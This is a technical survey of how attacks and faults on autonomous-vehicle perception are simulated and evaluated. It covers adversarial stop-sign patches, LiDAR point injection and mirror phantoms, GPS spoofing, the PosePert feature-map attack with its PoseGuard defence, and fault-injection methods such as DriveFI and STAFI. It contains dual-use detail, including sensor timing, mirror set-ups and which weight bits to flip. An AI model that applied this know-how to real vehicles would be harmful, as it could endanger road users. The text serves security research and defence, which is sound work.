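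A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. As a vehicle approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s². For example, a sign that is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres is 40 pixels wide at 20 metres and 80 at 10 metres. The vehicle covers 20 metres while the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels, but only 10 metres while it grows from 40 to 80. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally often, so too much of the optimisation went to large, nearby signs.

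The table compares the share of runs in which the vehicle crossed the stop line. A dash marks a speed that Wang and colleagues left out because the vehicle did not reliably stop for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Original attack, all listed speeds | SysAdv, 25 mph | SysAdv, 30 mph | SysAdv, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 0% | 40% | 100% | – |
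| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The redesign raised the average success rate against YOLOv5 only from 41% to 62%, but it raised the violation rate at 35 miles per hour from zero to 100%. Success near the braking point evidently matters far more than average success.

The zero results for the original attacks also depend on the vehicle. With Autoware.AI's tracker settings and gentle braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 miles per hour. An older T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign. Wang and colleagues are right that fooling a detector does not guarantee a traffic violation, but their results do not show that the older attacks are harmless.

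### Later tests in CARLA

Later experiments support the view that distance and timing matter. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), stop signs altered with several published patterns delayed a CARLA vehicle's automatic braking, and the vehicle drove past the sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers the opposite attack, which makes a vehicle stop for a fake sign. The paper attributes its attack's advantage over earlier ones mainly to range, because the vehicle recognised its fake sign from much farther away.

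*SlowPerception* (2024) slows the vehicle's perception instead of hiding a sign. In CARLA, it caused collisions or stop-sign violations in 97% of cases on average, while two earlier attacks caused none.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in OpenCDA, a driving system that runs in CARLA. The vehicle started its stopping procedure after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 kilometres per hour. With the patch, an undefended vehicle performed worse as its speed increased.

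They also varied the patch's brightness, which helps with the lighting question that the stopping experiment on TCP leaves open. They calculated the lightness of the patch as

L′ = (1 − ζ)·L + ζ·L_matched,

where L is the original lightness and L_matched is adjusted to the surroundings. At 40 kilometres per hour, the vehicle missed more than half of its stops with ζ = 0.6 and still more than 10% with ζ = 1. The surrounding light can therefore weaken a patch considerably without making it harmless. This was a different attack on a different system, so it does not show how TCP would react to a normally lit patch.

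The defence, AdROD, uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of the detector for each frame, so the attacker cannot optimise a patch for the exact version in use. In the mode that runs ten versions all the time, the vehicle missed no stops, even at 40 kilometres per hour with perception slowed to between 5 and 10 updates per second. The slower rates matter because the ten versions together processed only 5.4 images per second on a small onboard computer, compared with 66.9 for a single detector. In another mode, which saves computation by starting the extra versions only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, the vehicle occasionally missed a stop at 40 kilometres per hour.

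Wu and colleagues also optimised patches against the defence itself, but this raised the attack's success rate only from 19.5% to 25.7% of images. They report these adaptive attacks only for images, so the effect of such attacks on a driving vehicle remains untested.

Patches can also move with the vehicle. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern on the shirts of CARLA pedestrians to make SimLingo, a vision-language driving agent, stop for a stop sign that was not there. They chose SimLingo because it was the only agent in the PCLA collection that reliably stopped at stop signs. They hid the pattern in a picture of a red camellia and optimised it on the detector YOLOv5, without access to SimLingo's network.

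A single pedestrian wearing the pattern on a shirt never caused the vehicle to stop, because a shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. The experimenters therefore split the pattern between two pedestrians, who stood so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. This also had no effect while the pedestrians stood still. When they walked alongside the vehicle, and so stayed in view longer, it stopped in five of ten runs.

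The control runs weaken the case for the adversarial pattern. Two walking pedestrians with the unaltered flower on their shirts stopped the vehicle in three of ten runs, and two with plain shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three with the unaltered flower could easily be chance. On YOLOv5, the adversarial pattern succeeded in 33% of images and the unaltered flower in less than 1%. The optimisation clearly worked on the detector, but the driving results do not show that it made a large red flower more likely to stop the vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that the unaltered flower can stop the vehicle, which would make the attack possible for someone with no knowledge of machine learning.

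## Falsifying LiDAR, positioning and shared perception data

An experimenter can falsify LiDAR distances and satellite positioning coordinates by changing a few numbers in memory, without needing a patch that the camera records clearly enough to mislead the network. These attacks are easy to program, but it is also easy to make them stronger than any real attacker could.

### Points and positions in CARLA

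A real LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times its echo. If the echo arrives after time t, the distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. CARLA uses ray casting instead. At every step, it draws a straight line from the sensor in each laser direction and records where the line hits something. CARLA's documentation gives the number of points per laser and step as

n = points per second / (steps per second × number of lasers).

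With 600,000 points per second, 20 steps per second and 64 lasers, the number of points per laser in each step, n, is about 469. If the LiDAR turns ten times a second, each step covers half a turn, so neighbouring points are 0.38 degrees apart. An object straight ahead usually appears in every other reading, so a false object must follow the same pattern.

CARLA's simulated LiDAR can add random noise to distances, but its angles are always exact. By default, it drops 45% of points at random. False points added after this step are not thinned, so 100 of them form a denser object than one of the same size in the scene. The strength of a return depends only on distance and attenuation by the air, and a mirror in the scene does not redirect the beam. All points from one simulation step show the same instant, whereas a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre while a real LiDAR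 completes a turn.

CARLA's satellite-positioning (GNSS) sensor converts the vehicle's exact position on the map into latitude, longitude and altitude, then adds a bias and random noise, both zero by default. It does not simulate satellites or radio signals. A latitude bias of 0.00001 degrees shifts the reported position by about 1.1 metres. To make the offset grow during a drive, the experimenter has to intercept and alter the readings.

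### Adding, removing and moving points

To add a false point, the experimenter picks one of the sensor's beam directions and a false distance. The beam's true return should normally be removed, because a solid object would hide whatever is behind it. Other beams still pass between the false points and reach the real background, whereas a real object would block them. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this difference to detect attacks. Its spoofing attack succeeded about 80% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time once a program checked which objects should hide others. A simulation that handles occlusion wrongly therefore gives misleading results for such a defence.

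A test can hide an object by deleting its points, because a LiDAR treats a missing return as empty space, as *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) explains. But real removal attacks do not delete points neatly. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes one that fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, which drowns out the true echoes and leaves randomly scattered points. A test that only deletes the pedestrian's points leaves out this scatter, which might itself make the vehicle brake.

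Moving an object sideways changes which beams hit it. If the experimenter simply adds a metre to each coordinate, some points end up between the sensor's laser directions, where a real sensor could not have recorded them.

### Physical limits on false points

A real attacker has to hit the sensor with light at the right moment. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) gives the timing for the VLP-16, a LiDAR whose 16 lasers fire 2.304 microseconds apart in a cycle of 55.296 microseconds. If a false pulse arrives 10 nanoseconds late, its point appears 1.5 metres too far away. If it arrives one firing interval late, it is assigned to another laser and therefore to another vertical angle.

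To inject a chosen shape, the attacker must also know the sensor's scanning order. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its attack and predicts that LiDARs with randomised timing will resist it. Such LiDARs are less well protected against removal, because the attacker only has to overwhelm the true echoes. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), adaptive removal attacks still work against sensors with timing fingerprints. A simulated LiDAR with randomised timing should therefore scatter or reject injected shapes, but it may still lose real points.

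The number of false points matters too. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) placed 10 to 200 of them 5 to 8 metres in front of a vehicle, and 60 or more consistently fooled three detectors that used only LiDAR. But quantity alone may not be enough. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying recorded attack points at 100 different angles never made Apollo's LiDAR software detect an obstacle.

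The attacker also has to keep the beam on a moving sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that automatically tracks and aims at a vehicle's LiDAR (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). Editing points in memory skips the aiming, the timing and the sensor's own filters. To restore these limits, the experimenter can cap the number of points, restrict them to angles the attacker's equipment could reach, add timing errors and make the attack fail at random. The values should come from measurements on a real sensor.

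### False positions

False coordinates also need a plausible pattern over time. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) distinguishes spoofed positions that stay frozen while the vehicle moves, move while it stands still, or imitate a wrong turn. The study changed only the coordinates in recorded drives and left the camera clips and in-vehicle sensor data intact. A defence can therefore check the coordinates against the other data for contradictions, such as a frozen position while the wheels are turning.

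Arbitrary noise is a poor substitute. *GPS-IDS* (2024) recorded vehicles in CARLA's Town01 and then replaced each coordinate X with a random value drawn from

X′ ~ N(X + μ, σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that vehicle's readings. Taken literally, this adds the vehicle's average latitude to every latitude, so the size of the offset depends on where the town lies on the globe. The position also jumps between readings by distances comparable to the spread of the whole drive. A detector may find this much easier to spot than an offset that grows by a few centimetres per second. Because the changes came after the recording, they could not affect the driving either.

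### When an unaffected sensor helps

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate. A simple method weights each sensor by its precision. If GPS reports position x_G with standard error σ_G, and matching the LiDAR points to a map gives x_L with standard error σ_L, the combined position is

x = (x_G/σ_G² + x_L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_G² + 1/σ_L²).

If the GPS and LiDAR errors are both 0.1 metres, a false GPS offset of 2 metres shifts the combined position estimate by 1 metre. If the LiDAR error rises to 0.3 metres, perhaps on a road with few landmarks, the same offset shifts the estimate by 1.8 metres.

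*GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that false GPS data caused a position error of 4.79 metres on a sharp bend in CARLA, which fell to 0.36 metres when the vehicle located itself with a map and an unaffected camera. The separate errors in the two directions give totals of 3.39 and 0.29 metres, so the published totals are doubtful, but the error fell more than tenfold by either set of figures.

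Sensor fusion did not help against an attacker who chose GPS offsets carefully. *Drift with Devil* (2020) attacked only the GPS input of a system that also used other sensors. Random offsets of up to 10 metres achieved the attack's two goals in 3.7% and 0.2% of cases, while the paper's method, FusionRipper, achieved them in 98.0% and 97%. An experimenter who tries only random offsets would wrongly conclude that fusion stops the attack.

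*SoK* (2025) traces how sensor attacks can lead to collisions, and several of its paths from LiDAR attacks to collisions assume that LiDAR dominates sensor fusion. Researchers testing LiDAR attacks therefore have to report how the system weights its sensors.

### Phantom obstacles from mirrors

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, derived their false points from outdoor measurements. A mirror can send a LiDAR beam to another object and back, and the sensor then records a point behind the mirror at a distance of

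d = d_LM + d_MS,

where d_LM is the distance from LiDAR to mirror and d_MS the distance from mirror to object. With a mirror 4 metres away and an object 3 metres from it, the false point appears 7 metres away.

They measured these reflections with a real LiDAR and fitted formulas for the number of false points, their location and the probability that they appear. At each CARLA step, their program calculated the vehicle's distance from the mirror, drew a random number to decide whether the phantom appeared, and if so added a cluster of the predicted size. This method fits the limits on the number and location of false points much better than adding an arbitrary cluster. However, the program left all the original points in the scan, including those from beams the mirror would have redirected.

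The vehicle under attack was approaching a junction with another vehicle behind it. It braked from over 25 kilometres per hour to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. All three mirror set-ups listed in the results caused a collision:

| Distance | Tilt | Mirror area | False points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 30° | 0.18 m² | about 200 |
| 5 m | 45° | 0.36 m² | about 55 |
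| 7 m | 60° | 0.60 m² | about 25 |

The collision depends on how closely the second vehicle follows and how quickly it reacts. Yahia and colleagues used CARLA's BehaviorAgent, a rule-based program that normally gets other vehicles' positions from the simulator and does not process LiDAR. The braking therefore depends on the code that connected the false points to the agent, and provides little evidence of how a learned driving agent would respond.

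Their tests on a real car fill part of this gap. The car ran Autoware with CenterPoint, a learned LiDAR detector. The detector reported a false car with 65% confidence when they used four mirror panels and 74% when they used six. The false detection triggered emergency braking.

### A preprint with seven attacks

The preprint *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025), later published in the peer-reviewed journal *Applied Sciences*, covers cameras, LiDAR, GPS and event cameras. An event camera reports changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures. The experimenters ran more than 160 episodes in CARLA with a version of NEAT that uses colour and depth images.

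The false LiDAR data consisted of five clusters of 100 points each, at random positions 5 to 15 metres ahead. The LiDAR and the event camera were not connected to the driving agent, so false data from them cannot have caused any braking, although the preprint's summary table lists unnecessary braking and evasive manoeuvres as results. Only the colour and depth images were clearly part of the agent's input, and heavy noise in the colour images led to swerving and some crashes.

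The GPS attack replaced the function that returns the vehicle's position to the Python program. This does not change the reading of CARLA's own GNSS sensor, so the effect depends on which one the agent uses. The preprint reports that comparing the false position with the motion sensors stopped the attack, but it does not give the remaining position error. Another attack limited sensor updates to 20 per second, but the experiment collected only 10 per second, so the limit should have had no effect.

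The preprint also claims over 95% detection accuracy with fewer than 5% false alarms. That is implausible for the event camera, whose average anomaly score was 0.61 in normal driving, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 0.76 under attack. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with that standard deviation, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms would detect only about a third of the attacked frames.

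### PosePert: moving a detected vehicle by half a metre

Connected vehicles can also receive false data from each other. In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. They may exchange raw LiDAR points, bounding boxes or feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network calculates from the points. False messages about a vehicle's own speed or position are a separate problem, better studied in SUMO.

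*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) introduced PosePert, an attack on shared feature maps. The attacker controls a vehicle with a valid identity, so message signatures offer no protection. The attacker knows the perception network but not the victim's tracker, predictor or planner. The attack shifts the perceived position of a real vehicle by at most 0.5 metres per frame, rather than inventing a vehicle. A car 1.8 metres wide that appears 0.5 metres to one side still overlaps its true position by 1.3 metres, so many defences treat the two positions as the same car.

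**Detection.** The attacker simulates a LiDAR scan of the car at its false position from four surrounding viewpoints and converts it into features. Honest vehicles still report the true position, so the attacker multiplies the false features by a factor β, usually 2 or 3, to outweigh them. A small network called PertNet then corrects the result. The calculation takes about 36 milliseconds, fast enough to run for each LiDAR frame. In single-frame tests with larger shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, 75% to 94% of attacks on three models moved the detected box close enough to the target box that their overlap exceeded half of the area they covered together.

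The victim's tracker estimates the car's speed from its successive positions. If the false shift grows evenly to 0.5 metres over three 0.1-second intervals, the car appears to move sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. A tracker smooths its estimates, so the speed it calculates may be lower, but Zhang and colleagues found a cumulative tracking error of about 1.4 metres.

GRIP++, a learned predictor, uses two seconds of past movement to forecast the next two. Over those next two seconds, a sideways speed of 1.7 metres per second would carry the car another 3.3 metres, almost a full lane. An attacker with full knowledge of the predictor typically caused an average path error of 3 to 5 metres. The paper's headline figure of up to 10 metres is close to the error the attacker aimed for, about 9 metres, so 3 to 5 metres better describes a typical attack.

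The victim's adaptive cruise control brakes if the predicted path enters its lane. The attacker can also make a real obstacle appear to be outside the lane, so that the victim brakes too late.

### Recorded drives and closed-loop runs

Zhang and colleagues considered a case in the recorded drives dangerous when the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. These were open-loop tests, so they do not show whether the victim would have braked.

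| Test | Attacker's aim | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V, recorded in simulation | false braking | predicted path within 3 m | 19–50% of 102 cases |
| V2X-Real, recorded with real vehicles | false braking | predicted path within 3 m | 7–11% of 45 cases |
| CARLA, closed loop | false braking | vehicle brakes on a clear road | 9 of 12 runs |
| CARLA, closed loop | missed obstacle | braking starts late | 4 of 10 runs |

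The ranges cover different perception models, predictors and levels of attacker knowledge. The rate on real recordings was much lower, at three to five cases out of 45, which is a reason to be cautious about the simulated results. The closed-loop result of 9 out of 12 came from different scenes and used a different criterion, so it does not show that closed-loop driving triples the danger.

The closed-loop runs used CARLA 0.9.16 with only two collaborating vehicles, the victim and the attacker. In the false-braking runs, the victim slowed by an average of 11.7 kilometres per hour, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 kilometres per hour to 6.5. Another run counted as a successful attack although the victim only slowed to 18 kilometres per hour.

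In the missed-obstacle runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane. When the attack delayed braking, the time to collision fell from 2.6 to less than 1.5 seconds. In the worst case, the victim vehicle was still travelling at 22 kilometres per hour when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, from a collision. Two examples ended in impacts at 12.3 and 13.5 kilometres per hour.

The attack failed in one run because the false lane change was too far ahead for the cruise control to react. It failed in another because the attacker altered only every other frame, and the obstacle reappeared in the lane on an unaltered one. The success rates are uncertain both because there were few runs and because, on some roads, the attack caused braking in one run but not in a repeat.

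### PoseGuard and the 22 detections

Defences that compare entire feature maps missed most PosePert attacks because the shift changes less than 0.3% of the map. PoseGuard, the defence proposed in the same paper, examines individual objects in three stages:

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the vehicle's own.
2. It compares the shared detection with the one from the vehicle's own sensors and continues only if they disagree.
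3. It compares the features that each vehicle sent for that object and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the third stage detected 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks on simulated recordings and 49% to 53% on real ones. In the closed-loop tests, PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs, whether or not the attack changed the driving.

A detector has several chances to catch an attack during a run. If it catches 80% of altered frames independently, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of three. False alarms also accumulate. At a rate of 5% per check, 20 independent checks on unaltered data produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. PoseGuard's first two stages should reduce the number of checks, but all 22 runs contained an attack, so they do not measure how often the defence would interrupt normal driving. Even for this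 one attack, 22 detections are limited evidence, because a detector that catches 87% of attacked runs would have about a 5% chance of catching all 22.

The runs also used the same attack strength, β = 2, which makes the false features unusually large and easy to find. In single-frame tests without this amplification, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of attacks on the three simulated models, while 42% to 68% of attacks still moved the detected box close enough to the target. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could accept a lower success rate to stay hidden, but the closed-loop tests did not include such an attacker.

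With only two vehicles, a disagreement alone does not reveal which one is sending false data. The runs do not show how PoseGuard would perform with more honest vehicles, several attackers or other perception models. They also do not show whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent a crash, because Zhang and colleagues left the vehicle's response to future work. A vehicle could stop the attack by ignoring all shared data, but it would then miss the hidden objects that collaborative perception is meant to detect.

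## Injecting faults and searching for the dangerous ones

A vehicle can also receive wrong data by accident, for example when a cable works loose or a bit flips in memory. *VAP* (2024) attributes random bit flips to radiation and temperature changes, and counts these "soft errors" among the dominant errors in autonomous machines.

Testers look for the worst case when they simulate attacks, but for accidental faults, probability matters as much as effect. A fault that happens every day and causes a crash one time in a thousand is a greater risk than one that always causes a crash but happens once in a million years.

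The same injection code can simulate a fault or an attack. For example, a line that sets the throttle to its maximum can represent a damaged chip or an intruder on the vehicle's internal network. The two kinds of test differ in how the experimenter chooses the alteration and what they can conclude from the result.

### Location, type, start and duration

To repeat a fault exactly, the experimenter has to specify its location, type, start time and duration. For example, the front camera repeats its last image for 40 frames, starting at frame 400.

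| Fault | Location | What the injection code does |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | camera data | passes on the same image until the fault ends |
| Missing data | any sensor input | withholds the reading |
| Delay | sensor data or control commands | passes on each value k frames late |
| Noise | image, distance or position | adds a random number to each value |
| Changed weight | network parameters | replaces a stored parameter |
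| Flipped bit | memory or processor register | turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0 |

To simulate missing data, the experimenter must also choose what the agent receives instead, such as a black image or nothing. A flipped bit in a stored weight lasts until the computer reloads the network, even though its cause lasted only an instant, whereas a flipped bit in a processor register may affect only a single calculation.

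*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between permanent faults, temporary (transient) faults, and intermittent faults, which return at irregular intervals. A fault's probability means little without its duration. For intermittent faults, the experiment's program drew a random number in every control cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds, so a probability of 1% produced a fault roughly every 1.5 seconds. For permanent faults, it drew only once per run, so the same probability produced a fault in about one run in 100.

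One fault-injection experiment ran 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing a junction, about half of them with faults. Delayed data, missed vehicles and phantom vehicles all raised the odds of a collision. Errors in the perceived distance of other vehicles reduced the smallest gap between vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. The experiment used the OpenDS simulator, not CARLA, and injected the faults into vehicle positions taken from the simulator's ground truth, so it tested no learned component.

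### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

Computers often store each weight of a network as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent E, and 23 hold the fraction m. The value is

(−1)ˢ · 2^(E−127) · (1 + m/2²³).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 and m = 0. A single flip can turn it into very different numbers:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
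| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.125 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The network multiplies its inputs by this weight. A value of 0.50000006 makes no practical difference, while a value of 10³⁸ makes its term far larger than the others in the sum. Flipping any of the 23 fraction bits changes a weight by at most half its value, so about 72% of random flips are fairly mild.

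The direction of the flip matters too, because turning an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites one study that examined bit position, flip direction and the weight's sign, and another that found fixed-point numbers more robust than floating-point ones. In an 8-bit fixed-point format that runs from −1 to just below 1, a single flip can change a weight by at most 1.

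### AVFI and lost camera frames in CARLA

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) presents an early tool for injecting faults into a complete agent in CARLA, and tests it on an imitation-learning agent whose network received images from one forward-facing camera. The tool can alter sensor data, corrupt hardware components such as processors, delay or drop messages, and add noise to the network's weights. It records the share of missions the agent completes in time, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation.

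The published results are preliminary. Faults in the sensor data made both the success rate and the number of violations vary more widely. Violations per kilometre also increased significantly when the tool delayed the network's commands. One of the delays was 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second, which is long enough that more violations are unsurprising. The paper reports no results for noise in the weights. Piazzesi and colleagues later tested this kind of noise, but with only five runs per case.

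*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) gives exact figures for lost camera frames. CARLA supplied the images, while the driving software ran on a separate embedded computer (hardware-in-the-loop testing). The software had a learned perception module, a learned planner and a PID controller. The table shows the percentage of missions it completed in tests that engineers prepared by hand.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
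|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

The percentages are consistent with 240 runs per cell, which is enough to make the large differences credible. A camera fault that hardly affects following a vehicle can cause almost half of overtaking attempts to fail, so a single success rate for "lost frames" would hide the main result. Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in the computer's calculations. Flips in the control module did the most harm and flips in the perception module did the least, probably because no later module can correct a wrong steering command.

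FaultGene is a language model that writes such test scenarios from a description of the fault. The three manoeuvres ranked in nearly the same order in its scenarios, although overtaking at 10% frame loss succeeded somewhat more often, in 62.3% of runs.

### Choosing the moment by hazard analysis

A wrong throttle value that might do nothing on an empty road could cause a crash when the vehicle is close behind another. Two studies of openpilot used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to choose when to inject faults. In STPA, analysts list the system's control actions and work out in which situations each would be dangerous. For example, accelerating is dangerous when the vehicle is faster than the one ahead and its headway time, the gap divided by its own speed, is below two or three seconds.

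In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) ran openpilot 0.4.2 in its own PC simulator rather than CARLA. They used a substitute lane detector because openpilot's vision software was not open source. They altered radar, camera and vehicle sensor data in 5,640 runs guided by hazard analysis and another 5,640 with random start times.

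Guided and random injection each had 5,640 planned runs. In the guided runs, the dangerous situation arose only 3,678 times, and 1,316 of these faults (35.8%) led to a hazard. All the random faults took effect, and 1,634 (29.0%) led to a hazard. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guided injection covers hazards better, although they want larger experiments to confirm it. However, guided injection produced hazards in only 23.3% of its planned runs, so random injection produced more hazards for the same number of runs. The random faults also lasted until the end of the run, while the guided ones stopped when the dangerous situation ended, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the start time.

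Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, connected openpilot 0.8.9 to CARLA. They changed openpilot's throttle, brake and steering commands after the network had run, so they too did not test the network's resistance to faults. A simulated driver took control 2.5 seconds after noticing a warning or unusual behaviour.

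| Start | Duration | Size of the change | Runs | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | random, 0.5–2.5 s | fixed | 14,400 | 39.8% |
| random | 2.5 s | fixed | 1,440 | 53.5% |
| hazard analysis | random, 0.5–2.5 s | fixed | 1,440 | 26.9% |
| hazard analysis | hazard analysis | fixed | 1,440 | 76.6% |
| hazard analysis | hazard analysis | adjusted to avoid notice | 1,440 | 83.4% |

Zhou and colleagues compare the 83.4% with the 39.8% for random start and duration. But the rate was lowest when only the start was chosen by hazard analysis, so most of the improvement came from letting the alteration last as long as the situation required. The study did not include a test with a random start and an equally flexible duration, which would show how much the choice of start adds.

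Steering alterations led to a hazard within about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, before the simulated driver could react. The driver prevented many hazards from fixed throttle changes, but sometimes caused new ones by stopping in the lane. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some collisions.

### DriveFI's Bayesian search

DriveFI learns from recorded runs how an error spreads through the driving software and uses this to predict which faults are dangerous, whereas hazard analysis relies on rules that people write in advance. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested it on two driving stacks in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. NVIDIA's DriveAV drove three motorway scenarios in NVIDIA's simulator DriveSim, and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 drove three urban scenarios in CARLA. The well-known result of 561 critical faults comes only from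 Apollo in CARLA.

DriveFI measures safety by the margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The search works as follows:

1. Drive each scenario without faults and record the software's variables in every scene, meaning each camera frame. Each Apollo scenario has 2,400 scenes.
2. Fit a Bayesian network to these runs and to others with random faults. A Bayesian network is a set of variables in which each has a probability distribution that depends on the variables that influence it. The links follow the structure of the driving software, for example from the planner's throttle request to the final throttle command, and from one moment to the next.
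3. For a given scene, set one variable to a faulty value, such as full throttle. Cut the links from its usual causes, because the fault now determines its value.
4. Use the network to predict the vehicle's most likely speed, direction and position at the next moment, then calculate the new stopping distance.
5. Keep the fault if δ was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.
6. Repeat for every scene and fault type, then run the selected faults in the simulator, one at a time.

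Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 33.5 metres per second, has 114.2 metres of free road and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 33.5²/10, or 112.2 metres, to stop, which leaves a margin δ of 2 metres. If a throttle fault raises its speed to 34 metres per second, it needs 115.6 metres, and δ falls to −1.4 metres. With 200 metres of free road, the same fault would leave a margin of 84.4 metres, so DriveFI would discard it.

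With 41 fault types and 2,400 scenes, each Apollo scenario has 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per run, simulating them all would take 615 days. DriveFI selected its 561 faults from the three scenarios in less than four hours, not counting the random-fault runs that supplied training data. Simulating the selected faults took about another 54 hours and confirmed 460 (82%) as hazards, almost all of them collisions with a pedestrian.

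Random injection found no hazards in 5,000 runs over several weeks. Comparing this result with DriveFI's exaggerates DriveFI's advantage, because the random runs appear to include 2,400 that flipped bits in the graphics processor running DriveAV. Those runs used a different driving stack and simulator, and introduced much smaller errors. In DriveFI's own list, at least 460 of 295,200 faults are hazardous, or about one in 640. A random sample of 1,000 faults from that list would contain one or two hazardous ones on average, and none about 21% of the time. Random injection from the same list could therefore find hazards, though far less efficiently than DriveFI.

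The confirmed hazards all occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, for example when Apollo first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One scenario had no critical faults because no other vehicle was close. DriveFI most often targeted the throttle, the input to the PID controller and the obstacle type after sensor fusion. It never selected the output of the camera's object classifier, a learned component, which suggests that the other sensors made up for a single wrong classification.

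Faults that lasted longer were more dangerous. A single random error usually disappeared when new sensor data arrived, but in one Apollo run, 30 consecutive throttle errors left too little time to brake. Errors in a network's stored weights also last, but Jha and colleagues did not inject any because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory.

### STAFI: which bits to flip, and when

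Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped bits in the stored weights of Supercombo, the network in openpilot that estimates lanes, vehicles ahead and the vehicle's own path. Their method, STAFI, flips two bits at a time because common error-correcting memory can repair only one flipped bit per stored word, though it can detect two. The search does not require both bits to be in the same word, so some of the pairs it finds might do no harm on a computer with this memory.

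STAFI first ranks the weights by

I(w) = (g·w)²,

where g is the gradient of the network's path error with respect to the weight w. The product g·w estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. The program keeps the 100 highest-ranked weights and tries flipping their bits on recorded drives. To cause acceleration, it looks for the flip that moves the predicted path furthest forward, and to cause steering, the one that moves it furthest sideways. It keeps the best flip, then searches for another to add to it. Most of the selected bits were exponent or sign bits, as the example of the weight 0.5 would suggest.

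STAFI's ranking may miss dangerous weights. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets* cites a study that found weights close to zero were the most sensitive to bit flips in networks with low-precision weights. STAFI's formula ranks such weights low unless their gradient is large.

STAFI again uses STPA to choose when to inject faults. It activates the acceleration flips when the headway is short and the vehicle is faster than the one ahead, and the steering flips when the vehicle is close to the edge of its lane. In the tests, the vehicle started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle, a headway of 3.2 seconds. With a headway limit of 2.5 seconds, the acceleration flips would begin at a gap of about 39 metres.

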